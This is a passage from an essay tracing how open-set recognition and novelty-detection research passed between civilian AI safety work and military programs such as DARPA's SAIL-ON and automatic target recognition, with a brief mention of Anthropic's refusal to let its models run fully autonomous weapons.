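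Whether it is worse to miss a new object or to reject a familiar one depends more on the task than on whether the system is military or civilian. In one of Dietterich's experiments, a detector trained only on the letters A and B had to reject half of the familiar letters to miss fewer than 5% of the new ones. A car with the same trade-off would be useless because it would brake for half of ordinary traffic. An armed drone would pass up half the launchers it could recognise, but a commander might accept this to avoid hitting a cart. Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) accordingly write in *Open set recognition of aircraft in aerial imagery using synthetic template models* that target-recognition software must reject non-targets with high confidence. The same trade-off would be unacceptable in a ship's missile defence, because it would ignore half of the incoming missiles.

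### What passed in each direction

Open-set recognition is the clearest example of an idea that moved from civilian research to the military. It lets a classifier label an input "unknown" instead of forcing it to choose a known type. The National Science Foundation funded a project on it under the name "open vision", according to the grant database Grantome, though military agencies may have paid for other work in the field. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) extended the approach to deep neural networks with a method called OpenMax.

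Researchers were trying such methods on images of military interest before SAIL-ON existed. *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (2015) applied several to pictures from infrared cameras. In its 2019 call, DARPA credited open-set techniques to "a handful of researchers" but found the techniques too limited. Terrance Boult and five colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Learning and the Unknown*, also from 2019, which called existing techniques "genuinely insufficient" for unknown inputs. Boult then helped write the formal theory of novelty that came partly from SAIL-ON's teams, so DARPA was in effect paying civilian specialists to extend their own research.

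Open-set methods have stayed in use for target recognition. In *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, Sisti and Bennette (2022) discuss how to obtain the unfamiliar examples that some of these methods need. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) compared two models with OpenMax on satellite images of ships and found that both identified unknown objects better. The aim, much like CAML's, was to tell an operator whether to believe the software. The Defense Science Board had recommended this kind of borrowing in 2016 because commercial markets were advancing the technology much faster than the Pentagon was.

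Less has clearly passed from military work to civilian research. Scharre's warning did, and so did SAIL-ON's test environments, which the program's call for proposals encouraged teams to release as open source for other AI researchers. Kejriwal and Thomas were still publishing research on one of these, their Monopoly simulator, in 2025.

Recent civilian safety papers build mainly on civilian work. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs each cause of shift with a safety problem and shows how methods for one can be used on the other. It treats shift and safety as fields with separate research communities that still need to be connected, so there was hardly a unified civilian agenda for the military to shape.

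*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) starts from *Concrete Problems* and adds that a system's tools, permissions, feedback and the other actors around it can change as well as its data. This list resembles DARPA's definition of novelty, which covers agents, the environment and their interactions. The resemblance isn't evidence of borrowing, since anyone who studies systems that act in the world would probably make a similar list. The paper also notes that a larger shift isn't always more dangerous, as Boult and colleagues had found when they changed the physics of a balancing pole.

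Anthropic also raised the civilian concern with the Pentagon in refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, who defended that refusal in 2026, was the first author of *Concrete Problems*, which had described ten years earlier how learned systems fail in unfamiliar conditions without detecting the failure.
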